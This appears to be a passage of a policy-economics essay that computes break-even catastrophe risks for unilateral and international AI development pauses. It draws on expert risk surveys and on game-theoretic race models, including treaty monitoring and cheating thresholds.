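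The two-power row also assumes that other countries stay far behind or come under control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. If the full danger returned at that point and members kept up their restrictions for a decade, they would get about 5% of the protection in the first case, for a threshold of 10%, and 20% in the second, for a threshold of 2.5%. These are the same thresholds as in the table's first two rows. The treaty's drafters expect the two powers to be able to draw in or suppress nearly everyone else, and the 0.74% threshold depends on something like that happening.

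### Which input matters most

The threshold is P0 multiplied by three factors: 1 / s for low participation, 1 / (1 − λω) for relocation, and K / [(1 − d) + dβ] for cheating. These are 2, 2.5 and 1 for the lone country, and 1.02, 1.03 and 1.06 for the near-universal agreement. The next table shows how the thresholds change if one input is ten percentage points worse than expected.

| Arrangement | As planned | s lower by 0.1 | λ higher by 0.1 | d higher by 0.1 |
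|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country alone | 2.5% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| Two leading powers | 0.74% | 0.83% | 0.83% | 0.79% |
| Near-universal and verified | 0.56% | 0.62% | 0.62% | 0.59% |

For a country acting alone, leakage matters most, and it is also the input governments know least about. The carbon studies put it anywhere from below zero to 90%. The lone country's threshold would be 1.2% at 14% leakage, the average in one of the reviews, and 10% at 90% leakage. The danger of relocated work, ω, has a similarly large effect because 60% of the work moves. If ω rose from 1 to 1.5, the lone country's threshold would go from 2.5% to 10%. The same change would leave the threshold for near-universal agreement at 0.56%, since hardly any work moves under such an agreement.

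Allies lower the lone country's threshold by raising s from 0.5 to 0.7 and cutting λ from 0.6 to 0.4. The first change alone would lower it to 1.8%, the second alone to 1.7%, and both together to 1.2%.

At the near-universal end of the table, a ten-point change makes about the same difference to the threshold whichever input it affects. A negotiator can be fairly sure that a near-universal agreement covers more than 88% of the activity, but nobody can be as sure that its chance of collapse is below 20%. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that its Plan A collapses or becomes seriously impaired at 48%. With d at that value, the near-universal threshold would be 0.77%. If collapse also left the risk about 19% higher than with no agreement (β = −0.5), the threshold would be 1.4%, higher than for a smaller but more durable agreement among allies.

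### Uncertain inputs

No government will know λ, ω or d in advance. The obvious way to deal with this is to work out a threshold for each possibility and average them, but that gives wrong answers. A restriction is worth its cost if its average benefit exceeds its average cost, so the calculation should average K and R first and divide afterwards:

P* = P0 × (average K) / (average R)

Suppose that leakage from the lone country is equally likely to be 30% or 90%. The threshold is then 2.5%, because R is either 0.35 or 0.05 and averages 0.2. Averaging the thresholds for the two cases, 1.4% and 10%, would give 5.7%. This is too high because it gives too much weight to the case with 90% leakage, where the threshold is high because the restriction achieves almost nothing, but the resident still can't lose more than the $20,000.

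Thresholds can't be averaged when R can be negative, because a negative R has no threshold. Suppose K is 1 and R is equally likely to be 0.4, which gives a threshold of 1.25%, or −0.1, which gives none. The average R is 0.15, so P* is 0.5% / 0.15, or 3.3%. At that level of risk, each resident gains $33,300 if the restriction works and loses the same amount if it backfires.

Uncertain inputs may also be correlated. Suppose relocated work is equally likely to be modest and fairly safe (λ = 0.2, ω = 0.5) or extensive and reckless (λ = 0.8, ω = 1.5). The average of λω is then 0.65, and the lone country's threshold is 2.9%. Multiplying the average λ of 0.5 by the average ω of 1 would give 0.5 and a threshold of 2%, which is too low because it ignores that extensive relocation and reckless work occur together.

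The same caution applies to the risk, because R may vary with it. The lone country might think the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 4%, and that R averages 0.2. The average risk is 2.5%, so the restriction appears to break even. But if the 4% case is a race in which most of the work moves abroad, R might be 0.1 in that case and 0.3 in the 1% case. The average benefit is then $14,000, against a cost of $20,000. If the restriction instead works better when the danger is greater, with the two values of R swapped, the average benefit is $26,000.

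Charles Jones finds the best level of spending on AI safety separately in each run of his simulation, and these levels average 8.1% of GDP. That average summarizes the range of opinion that his inputs allow. A government has to choose one level before it knows which run describes the real world, so it should look for the level with the best average result across runs, which may not be 8.1%.

### The chance of drawing others in

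A country that acts alone may lead others to join. Suppose there is a 20% chance that its restriction brings in the other leading power, producing the two-power deal in the table, and an 80% chance that nothing changes. Then K averages 0.98 and R averages 0.28 (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.612), and the lone country's threshold falls from 2.5% to 1.7%.

The chance of drawing in the other power matters more when the restriction works worse alone. With 90% leakage, a 20% chance cuts the threshold from 10% to 3.0%. If relocated work is 1.8 times as dangerous, a restriction that stays unilateral has no threshold, but the chance of drawing in the other power gives it one of 6.7%, assuming relocated work remains that dangerous after the other power joins. The effect on a two-power deal is much smaller. A 50% chance that the deal grows into the near-universal agreement lowers its threshold only from 0.74%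 to 0.63%.

Reversing the calculation gives the minimum chance of drawing other countries in that would justify acting alone. That minimum is 11% if the risk of catastrophe is 2%, and about 60% if the risk is about 1.05%, which is Toby Ord's estimate converted to a decade.

Only the increase in the chance of a deal that results from the country going first counts in the restriction's favor. A deal the other power would have agreed to anyway does not. Going first could even make a deal less likely, because a country that has already stopped has less to offer in exchange. If a deal had a 30% chance without the restriction and a 20% chance with it, the lone country's threshold would be 3.6%, higher than if no deal were possible at all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also raises the possibility that a pause that comes too early looks pointless and makes people less willing to pause later.

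There is little evidence about how large the effect would be. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training, partly in response. The two competitors acted at around the same time, but they were responding to the same letter and the same worrying incidents, so it isn't clear that either influenced the other. Both are also subject to American law, so their actions are weak evidence of how China would respond to an American restriction.

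Unilateral restrictions, at least, look plausible. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make monthly forecasts about AI. In a survey of the panel from May and June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Blocking one release costs much less than the restriction in the example, and it gives other governments less of an example to follow.

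### The lives that delay costs

Every threshold so far is a multiple of P0, which depends on the $20,000 cost in lost income. Delaying AI might also mean more people die. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence under human control could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

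His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have an average of 40 years left. If ageing no longer killed anyone, and everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching at a risk P of killing everyone therefore increases life expectancy if:

(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40

The two sides are equal when P is about 97%. This is a break-even probability for a permanent, perfectly effective ban, where C is everything superintelligence would bring. It depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If people gained only 20 years, for a total of 60, the threshold would be 33%.

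Most restrictions are temporary, and a smaller version of the argument applies to them. Suppose the restriction makes each resident forgo a 1% gain in their chance of survival. At $10 million per life, this costs $100,000 and raises C from $20,000 to $120,000:

P0 = $120,000 / $4 million = 3%

Every threshold in the first table is then six times as high. The lone country's rises from 2.5% to 15%, the allies' from 1.2% to 7.3%, the two powers' from 0.74% to 4.4%, and the near-universal agreement's from 0.56% to 3.3%. The lone country's threshold is still 4.5 times the near-universal agreement's, because P0 cancels when one threshold is divided by another. The calculation assumes that the lost lives shrink along with the lost income when an agreement ends early.

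The 1% is illustrative. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people die in a decade, or 7.8% of the world's population. A 1% gain in survival therefore means AI would have prevented about an eighth of those deaths. If it had prevented all of them, P0 would be about 20% and the lone country's threshold about 99%.

Forecasts of AI's medical benefits are far below 1,400 years, but still large enough to matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a survey of the expert panel from June and July 2026. The median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. If that ten-year gap opens steadily between now and 2100, a ten-year delay would mean each person loses about 1.35 years of life. Spreading the $10 million value of a life over 40 remaining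 years gives $250,000 a year, so the loss would be about $338,000, or 3.4% of that value. The extra time comes at the end of life, so discounting it at 3% a year reduces the loss to about 1.8%. P0 would be 8.9% without discounting and 5.0% with it.

This makes the 1% look low if the restriction holds back medicine as much as everything else, but it doesn't have to. Jones mentions concentrating on narrow AI, such as medical research, as one way to reduce the danger, and a restriction that exempted such systems would give up fewer of the lives AI could save. Many of the panel's experts also doubted that new treatments would quickly reduce deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which they attributed to poverty and weak health systems.

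Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk over time. In most cases the best delay is no more than a few years. It is longer if the initial risk is very high and research is slow, or if people care less about the distant future. He suggests moving quickly until the technology is ready, then pausing for months or a few years before using it fully, because researchers will learn most from studying the finished system. The example's ten-year restriction is longer than most of these delays.

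Bostrom's timing models attribute about three times too many deaths to a short delay. They give everyone the same constant risk of death, 1 in 40 a year, which matches a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. The actual rate is 170,000 deaths a day, or about 0.78% of the population a year, and it will rise as people who are currently alive get older. If a ten-year universal restriction permanently removes 40% of the risk, and success brings 1,400 years of life, then counting only years of life, the restriction breaks even at a risk of about 40% with Bostrom's death rate and about 16% with the actual one.

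Some people also lose more from delay than others, and a single national threshold doesn't show these differences. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch. If AI would prevent an eighth of deaths, someone with a 40% chance of dying within the decade would give up a 5-percentage-point gain in their chance of survival by waiting, and their P0 is about 13%. For someone with a 1% chance of dying, P0 is about 0.8%.

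The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, considers their wellbeing but not most of their other preferences, and doesn't mention consent. He thinks the average person would refuse even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. In his view, a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. A formula based on life expectancy also gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97% of people, although the second leaves survivors who could have descendants.

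Counting future people increases L and lowers the threshold. Valuing them as much as another generation the size of today's would double L to $20 million per resident. With the 1% loss of survival, P0 would then fall from 3% to 1.5%, and the lone country's threshold from 15% to 7.5%. When Jones added modest concern for a future population as large as today's to his simulations, average spending on safety rose from 8.1% to 18.4% of GDP, and the share of runs with no spending fell from 33% to 15%.

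Bostrom accepts much of this. He left the interests of future generations for later work, and in a preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. He also warns that a pause could move work to less scrupulous developers, encourage covert projects, and let computing power accumulate, causing a sudden leap when the pause ends. The formula already includes these effects through λω, d and β. It leaves out his worry that enforcement could require an oppressive state, a harm that would have to be added to C.

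### What experts think the risk is

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control over humanity's future. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, explains in its *FAQ* that the survey tested several wordings of the question, including one limited to the next hundred years. The medians were all 5% or 10%.

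At a constant rate, a risk of 5% over a century is 0.51% per decade, almost exactly the base threshold. The next table converts several estimates in this way, assuming that the researchers' answers refer to a century. For the panel, it uses the increase in risk between 2030 and 2050.

| Estimate | As stated | Per decade | Arrangements that it justifies at P0 = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in an older forecasting study | 0.12% by 2100 | 0.016% | None |
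| Median panel expert, slow AI progress | 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 | 0.46% | None |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 | 5% | 0.51% | None |
| Mean of AI researchers, 2023 | 16.2% | 1.8% | Allies, both two-power deals, near-universal |
| Median panel expert, rapid AI progress | 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 | 2.0% | Allies, both two-power deals, near-universal |
| Concerned experts in the older study | 20% by 2100 | 2.9% | The same, and one country alone at 60% leakage |
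| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic | Over 10% within a decade | Over 10% | Every arrangement that has a threshold |

If delay also gives up a 1% gain in survival, P0 is 3%. In that case, only Hubinger's estimate justifies any of them, and it doesn't justify acting alone.

The older study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together people concerned about AI and people sceptical of the danger to find the sources of their disagreement. Neither group moved far towards the other. The best short-term question they identified was expected to close only about one point of the roughly 20-point gap between them. The sceptics' estimate is about one-thirtieth of the base threshold, so no form of participation would make the example's restriction worthwhile for them. By the concerned group's estimate, the restriction can be worthwhile even if one country acts alone, and the form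 of the agreement determines how much is gained.

Hubinger, a safety researcher, gave his figure in September 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes him saying that the risk from present models is low, but that he worries about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves. Other prominent people's estimates are just as far apart. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 10–25% from Dario Amodei, around 20% from Elon Musk and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun thinks catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who put the probability of catastrophe at 10–20%, said anyone giving such a number was making a "wild guess".

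Whether the lone country breaks even depends on the period that the median researcher's 5% covers. If it covered the next 20 years instead of a century, the risk would be 2.5% per decade, which would be enough.

The choice between the median and the mean also matters. The benefit of a restriction is proportional to the probability, so a government that gave every researcher's answer equal weight should use the mean, which favours the 1.8% figure over the 0.51% one. But the mean depends heavily on the minority who gave very high answers, and a government might reasonably give those less weight.

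Some of the estimates describe smaller catastrophes than the one in the example. The panel's question was about AI killing over a tenth of the world's population within five years. If exactly 10% died, L would be $1 million per resident and every threshold would be ten times as high. The 2.0% estimate would then fall below all of them, including the 5.6% for the near-universal agreement. The true thresholds lie between these cases, because some of the catastrophes the experts had in mind would kill far more people.

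The highest estimates from a large group come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts in three rounds and showed them each other's reasoning between rounds. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. However, a catastrophe could be as small as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A million deaths worldwide is about one person in 8,000, which at $10 million per life is a loss of $1,250 per person, so even certainty of that loss could not justify a cost of $20,000. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

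Both groups of experts also provide some evidence on r, the share of the risk that a fully effective restriction would remove. In the panel's forecasts, the risk by 2100 is 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. If a restriction could make rapid progress slow, r would be 0.8, and P0 would be 0.25% instead of 0.5%. But the slow forecast may describe a world where progress is difficult, and a world where the law slows progress could be more dangerous.

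Saeri and colleagues asked experts about a milder change, in which governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The experts' estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, a reduction of about 44%. This is close to the example's r of 0.4, but the measures would probably cost much less than $20,000 per resident. If governments would take those measures anyway, the relevant P is the risk that remains afterwards. A 2.5% risk would fall to about 1.4%, so a lone country that had been exactly at break-even would need a better reason, or more partners, to go ahead.

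## How a rival's gain changes the threshold for acting alone

The costs counted so far are lost income and lost years of life. A country that holds back alone may also lose power, because a rival that builds far more capable AI first could gain a decisive military advantage or dictate terms to everyone else. The simple formula leaves this out because it treats the cost C as fixed, while the loss of power depends on what the rival does.

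A rough version of the loss fits into the running example. Suppose a resident of the country acting alone values its independence at $100,000, as much as they would pay to avoid a 1% chance of death. Suppose also that the country is certain to lose it by holding back and certain to keep it otherwise. Both assumptions are illustrative. Independence is worth something only if no catastrophe happens, so the average loss is $100,000 × (1 − P). With 60% leakage, the restriction's protection is worth $800,000 × P, and the break-even condition is:

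$20,000 + $100,000 × (1 − P) = $800,000 × P

A rival's gain raises the threshold for acting alone from 2.5% to 13%. If independence were worth $1 million to each resident, a tenth of the value of their life, the threshold would be 57%. An agreement that also restrains the rival avoids this loss.

### Four possible outcomes

In a real race, neither side is certain to win, and each side's best choice depends on what the other does. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, models this as a game in which two countries each choose to pause AI development or advance. In Gan's example, surviving is worth 1 to a country and strategic control is worth another 4. If both countries make the same choice, each gets half of the control. If only one advances, it gets all of it. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A catastrophe destroys the value of both survival and control. Its probability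 is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do.

Each country's average payoffs are:

- Both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- Both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- Wait while the rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6
- Advance while the rival waits: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

Each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries advance and get 1.0 each, although each would have got 2.5 if both had paused.

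### How high the risk has to be

The 40% risk is one of Gan's illustrative inputs. To find break-even probabilities, the calculation below varies P, the chance of catastrophe if both countries advance in a race. It holds the payoffs and the ratios between the risks fixed, so the chance of catastrophe is P / 2 if only one country advances and P / 4 if neither does.

Pausing together is better than racing at any level of risk, because it saves 0.6 in costs, removes three quarters of the danger, and lets each country keep its half of the control.

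Pausing alone is harder to justify. If the rival is advancing, a country that waits saves 0.6 and raises its chance of surviving by P / 2. It gives up half of the control, worth 2, which it would have enjoyed with probability 1 − P. Waiting is better if:

0.6 + P / 2 > 2 × (1 − P)

This holds only if P is above 56%.

If nobody is checking and the rival keeps its promise to pause, the probability of catastrophe, P, must be even higher for a country to do better by keeping its own promise. The country gets 2.8 − 0.75P by keeping its promise and 4.2 − 2.5P by breaking it, so keeping it is better only if P is above 80%.

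| Risk of a race | Both pause | Both race | Wait while the rival advances | Advance while the rival waits | Stable result without monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.73 | 1.90 | 0.75 | 3.95 | Both race |
| 40% | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 3.20 | Both race |
| 60% | 2.35 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 2.70 | One advances, one waits |
| 90% | 2.13 | −0.50 | 0.35 | 1.95 | Both pause |

When the probability of catastrophe is between 56% and 80%, each country would advance if its rival waits and wait if its rival advances. This is the game of chicken, and it rewards whichever government convinces the other that it will never stop. A government that says publicly that the risk is too high to race makes it safer for its rival to advance.

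### The value of control

The 56% depends heavily on how much a country values control compared with survival, and no evidence fixes either number. Gan doesn't try to estimate them. With the other inputs unchanged, the threshold for pausing alone is:

(value of control − 1.2) / (value of control + value of survival)

The 1.2 is twice the 0.6 that a country saves by pausing. The table shows how far the thresholds move.

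| Value of control | Value of survival | Pausing alone | Keeping a promise without monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 27% | 40% |
| 4 (Gan's example) | 1 | 56% | 80% |
| 10 | 1 | 80% | Never worthwhile |
| 4 | 40 | 6.4% | 12% |

In the last row, a country values its survival ten times as much as strategic control. That seems closer to how most people would weigh the two, but this ratio is also a guess. Governments may put more weight on control than their citizens do, or may consider defeat by a rival almost as bad as destruction.

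In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report on using AI chips to enforce treaties, Aarne and Petrie (2025) try to narrow the range by comparing the value of winning a race safely with the value of cooperating. If states value territory and other resources in proportion to the amount they hold, winning is worth 2 to 10 times as much as cooperating, depending on how much of the world's resources a state would have had anyway. If states mostly want to keep what they have, the ratio is close to 1. Aarne and Petrie settle on a ratio of 1.5 or less. In Gan's example, surviving with full control is worth 5 and surviving with half is worth 3, a ratio of about 1.7.

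### Whether a second racer adds to the danger

Gan's example assumes that two racing countries are twice as dangerous as one, so a country that stops halves the risk even if its rival keeps racing. If one racing country is enough to create the whole risk, the same payoffs give very different thresholds. Keeping a promise to pause requires a risk of only 33%, because a country that cheats creates the whole risk itself. Pausing alone requires a risk of 70%, because it no longer reduces the danger.

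When the probability of catastrophe is between 33% and 70%, each country would pause if it trusted the other to pause and would race if it didn't. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they expect the other to leave. Mutual racing is easier to escape here than in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither country gains by cheating if the other keeps the agreement.

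Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence has this form, which they call a trust dilemma. In their view, the beliefs that might motivate the United States to race also make racing self-defeating. If superintelligence would bring decisive military power, a race raises the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of AI, so a state that puts survival first should prefer to cooperate.

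Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in the RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that the race can take either form. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, two countries choose between steady and accelerated development, and one of them gets AGI first. If either accelerates, both bear the same expected loss from catastrophe. A mutual commitment to steady development is stable if this expected loss exceeds what a country gains on average by accelerating while its rival develops steadily.

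Suppose that being first instead of second is worth 1, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%. Breaking a mutual commitment not to accelerate then gains 0.3 on average. If a catastrophe is a loss of 9, the commitment is stable when acceleration brings a risk above 0.3 / 9, or 3.3%. But if the rival is already accelerating, a country bears the same expected loss whether or not it accelerates too, so accelerating gains 0.3 at any level of risk. No probability of catastrophe justifies holding back alone in this model. The result would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

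They also consider countries that choose again each round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is then easier to sustain if steady development earns more from ordinary AI products before then than rushed development does. Those earnings matter more if AGI is far off.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a race that is already under way and reaches the bleakest conclusion. Two players are each able to deploy AGI, and the first to do so takes almost the whole prize. If the system escapes control, both suffer the same disaster. Ignoring any share for the loser, the payoffs are:

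- First to deploy: (1 − P) × prize − P × disaster − investment
- Second: −P × disaster

The expected disaster is the same whether a player or its rival deploys first, so the size of the disaster does not affect the player's choice. Deploying first is better if (1 − P) × prize exceeds the investment.

Suppose the investment is 1, the prize 10 and the disaster 100. A developer with no rival would deploy only if the risk were below 8.2%, but one who expects a rival to deploy would go first at any risk below 90%. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which players deploy despite an expected loss, which here runs from 8.2% to 90%. If the disaster were ten times as large, the region would start at 0.9% and still end at 90%, so fear of a larger disaster doesn't slow the race in this model.

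This result holds only if waiting has no effect on the risk. Suppose waiting cut the chance of disaster by one percentage point, perhaps because a rival without a competitor would spend more time on safety. If a disaster means a loss of 1,000, that point would be worth 10, as much as the whole prize. The same arithmetic can favour racing. If a developer believes its own system is one point less likely to cause disaster than its rival's, it expects to gain the same 10 by going first. Tan calls this the saviour premium and thinks it helps explain why leaders of AI companies who warn about the danger keep building.

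Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for twice the cost of the disaster. Nobody could collect the money after an extinction, but Tan argues that the threat could still deter developers, who don't know in advance how bad a failure would be. The other is to share the prize. In the example, if the loser kept 45% of it, racing would never be worthwhile, because the winner's extra share would be less than the investment.

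*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, responds to claims that no agreement is possible unless the risk is well above 50%. In the essay's model, nobody gains or loses if both sides pause, the winner of a race takes from the loser, and a catastrophe ruins both. A mutual pause is stable above a risk of:

1 / (1 + how many times worse a catastrophe is than winning is good)

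This break-even probability is 50% if a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Pausing alone is worthwhile only if catastrophe is certain. The author accepts in a reply to a reader that this conclusion changes if the loser's AI could also escape control, because stopping would then remove some of the danger, as in Gan's example.

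In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), stopping removes some danger for another reason. A country that pauses to make its AI safe may still win, and if it does, no catastrophe follows. Racing makes a country more likely to win but carries a 15% risk of losing control. Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad losing control must be, relative to a safe win, for a country to pause. For two evenly matched countries that know fairly well what building superintelligence requires, and with nothing for the loser, it must be 1.6 times as bad if the rival also pauses and 8.9 times as bad if the country pauses alone.

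More uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence favours restraint. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty lowers the two figures to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then gives a smaller advantage. If the loser instead keeps 30% of the winner's benefit, the original figures fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

In an unequal race, the leader has less to fear from pausing, and the country behind has more to gain from cutting corners. If the leader's chance of winning an even race is above about 79%, there is a range of costs in which the leader pauses even though its rival races, and the rival races because the leader has paused. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion.

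Their formulas can also give a break-even risk, which the table shows for evenly matched countries. The table holds the speed advantage from racing fixed and assumes that losing control is nine times as bad as a safe win is good. It also compares the results with those of the other models, using the illustrative values above. The comparison is only approximate because the models use different scales.

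| Model | Keeping a mutual pause without monitoring | Pausing alone while the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's payoffs, two racers twice as dangerous as one | 80% | 56% |
| Gan's payoffs, one racer creates the whole risk | 33% | 70% |
| Abraham and colleagues, catastrophe costs 9 | 3.3% | Never worthwhile |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, catastrophe nine times as bad | 10% | Only if certain |
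| Roussel and colleagues, lost control nine times as bad | 3.9% | 15% |
| Tan, prize ten times the investment | Not covered | 90% |

These thresholds apply to the whole risk of a race, however long it lasts, so they aren't comparable to per-decade estimates. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5% is above two of the thresholds for a mutual pause, and Dario Amodei's estimate of 10–25% reaches three of them. Only the upper part of Amodei's range would justify pausing alone, and only in one model. Aarne and Petrie point out that surveys ask about the overall risk, which allows for countries cooperating. The risk of an unrestrained race is presumably higher.

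Roussel and colleagues believe that governments see losing control of AI as increasingly harmful, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but not how governments would weigh a catastrophe against defeat by a rival. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a more pessimistic RAND paper, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse or loss of control, could create the conditions for cooperation.

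### The odds that make cheating pay

In the earlier calculations, the defection probability, d, was an input. In a game-theoretic model, a government cheats if it expects to gain, so the chance of cheating depends on the risk, the prize and the monitoring.

Aarne and Petrie apply this to agreements that rely on special processors attached to AI chips. The processors could prove what a chip had been doing or block forbidden work. A government that cheats does so secretly, and once its rival finds out, both race. Cooperation is worth 1, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. The agreement is stable if:

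value of winning × (1 − P) × cheater's chance of winning < 1

With a value of 1.5 and a 10% risk, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater has a better than 74% chance of winning. If inspectors discover the cheating quickly, the cheater's head start is small and its chance of winning stays near 50%. Aarne and Petrie think a good verification system would make a 74% chance very unlikely.

The same condition gives a break-even probability. If a cheater has a 90% chance of winning, honesty is the better choice when the risk is above 26%. If the cheater is sure to win, that threshold rises to 33%. The report gives this last limit as 1 divided by the value of winning, or 67%, but its own condition gives 1 minus that figure. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, a 10% risk deters only cheaters whose chance of winning is below 56%.

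The condition also applies to a leading country deciding whether to sign. A country with an 80% chance of winning the race would prefer an equal agreement if the risk were above 17%. At a lower risk, its rival could offer concessions to make signing worthwhile.

Aarne and Petrie accept that their model probably understates the temptation to cheat. Most governments would rather lose to human rivals than have AI destroy everyone, so defeat should be worth more than zero. The temptation also depends on how the rules are enforced. Chips that block violations stop most cheaters, but a government that finds a way around them could get far ahead while its rivals' chips still restrict them.

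### Why a 32% chance of detection can be enough

Gan's model asks how much monitoring an agreement needs. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it overtakes its rival before anyone notices. If the rival finds out in time, it resumes development, and both countries get 1.0 from the race that follows. A country that keeps its promise gets 2.5. When the chance of detection is 32%, cheating yields:

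0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5

Cheating has a lower average payoff than honesty when the chance of discovery is above 32%. Such a low chance can deter cheating because, compared with keeping the promise, a cheater loses 1.5 if discovered and gains only 0.7 if not.

At the deterrence threshold, a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring. Gan also assumes that governments care only about average payoffs, that there are no false alarms, and that both sides agree on what each outcome is worth. A reckless government, or one that values control more than its rival realises, could cheat at a detection rate that was supposed to deter it.

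### Why the agreement runs out

The 32% is the chance of detecting cheating in time, so the monitoring required depends on how long the cheater takes to win. Gan's follower starts six months behind and would at first need 12 months to overtake the leader, so monitors would have to find a violation within about 31 months on average. Under Gan's assumption about monitoring costs, this lowers each country's payoff from cooperation by 0.86, to 1.64, which is still well above the 1.0 from racing.

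As computing power grows, the 12 months shrink to 8.6 for a follower that starts cheating a year into the pause, and to 7.1 for one that starts at month 18. Inspectors need to work faster to keep the chance of timely detection at 32%, and faster monitoring costs more.

The pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. The cost of enough monitoring to deter cheating reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the response time falls to 6.9 months. After that, at least one side prefers to race. At month 24, cooperation would be worth only 0.70 after paying for monitoring.

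The leader's measured advantage does not change during this time, so governments that judged the agreement's safety by the gap between the two countries' AI systems would miss the danger. The table shows how the deadline moves when one of Gan's inputs changes.

| Change | Last month in which the agreement is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
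| Resuming development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| The leader would get 60% of the control in a race | 2.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never worthwhile |

The pause in the example lasts 36 months. The 31.8 in the table means that, from 31.8 months into the pause, a cheater no longer has enough time to overtake before development resumes.

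An equal split of power makes an agreement fairer but harder to protect, because equal rivals have less time to respond to cheating. In the last row of the table, a follower still six months behind would overtake in 4.4 months. Half-price monitoring would make an agreement between these two countries possible at first. In the row where the leader would get 60% of the control, the weaker side gains less from cooperating, so it is more tempted to cheat.

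Gan's deadline rests on the assumption that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the same simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader resumes on schedule and reaches the most advanced stage first, at month 39.6. If only reaching that stage first mattered, the follower's cheating would not be decisive. The deadline therefore applies to a temporary lead that a country could use at once, for example to carry out a cyberattack.

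### When the threat to resume is not believable

Monitoring deters cheating only if the country that discovers it would respond by resuming development. That country faces the same choice as one deciding whether to pause alone, and racing is better than waiting only if the risk of catastrophe from a race is below 56%. Above that level, the country would rather let the cheater win than join a race that will probably kill everyone. The cheater knows this, so the chance of discovery doesn't deter it.

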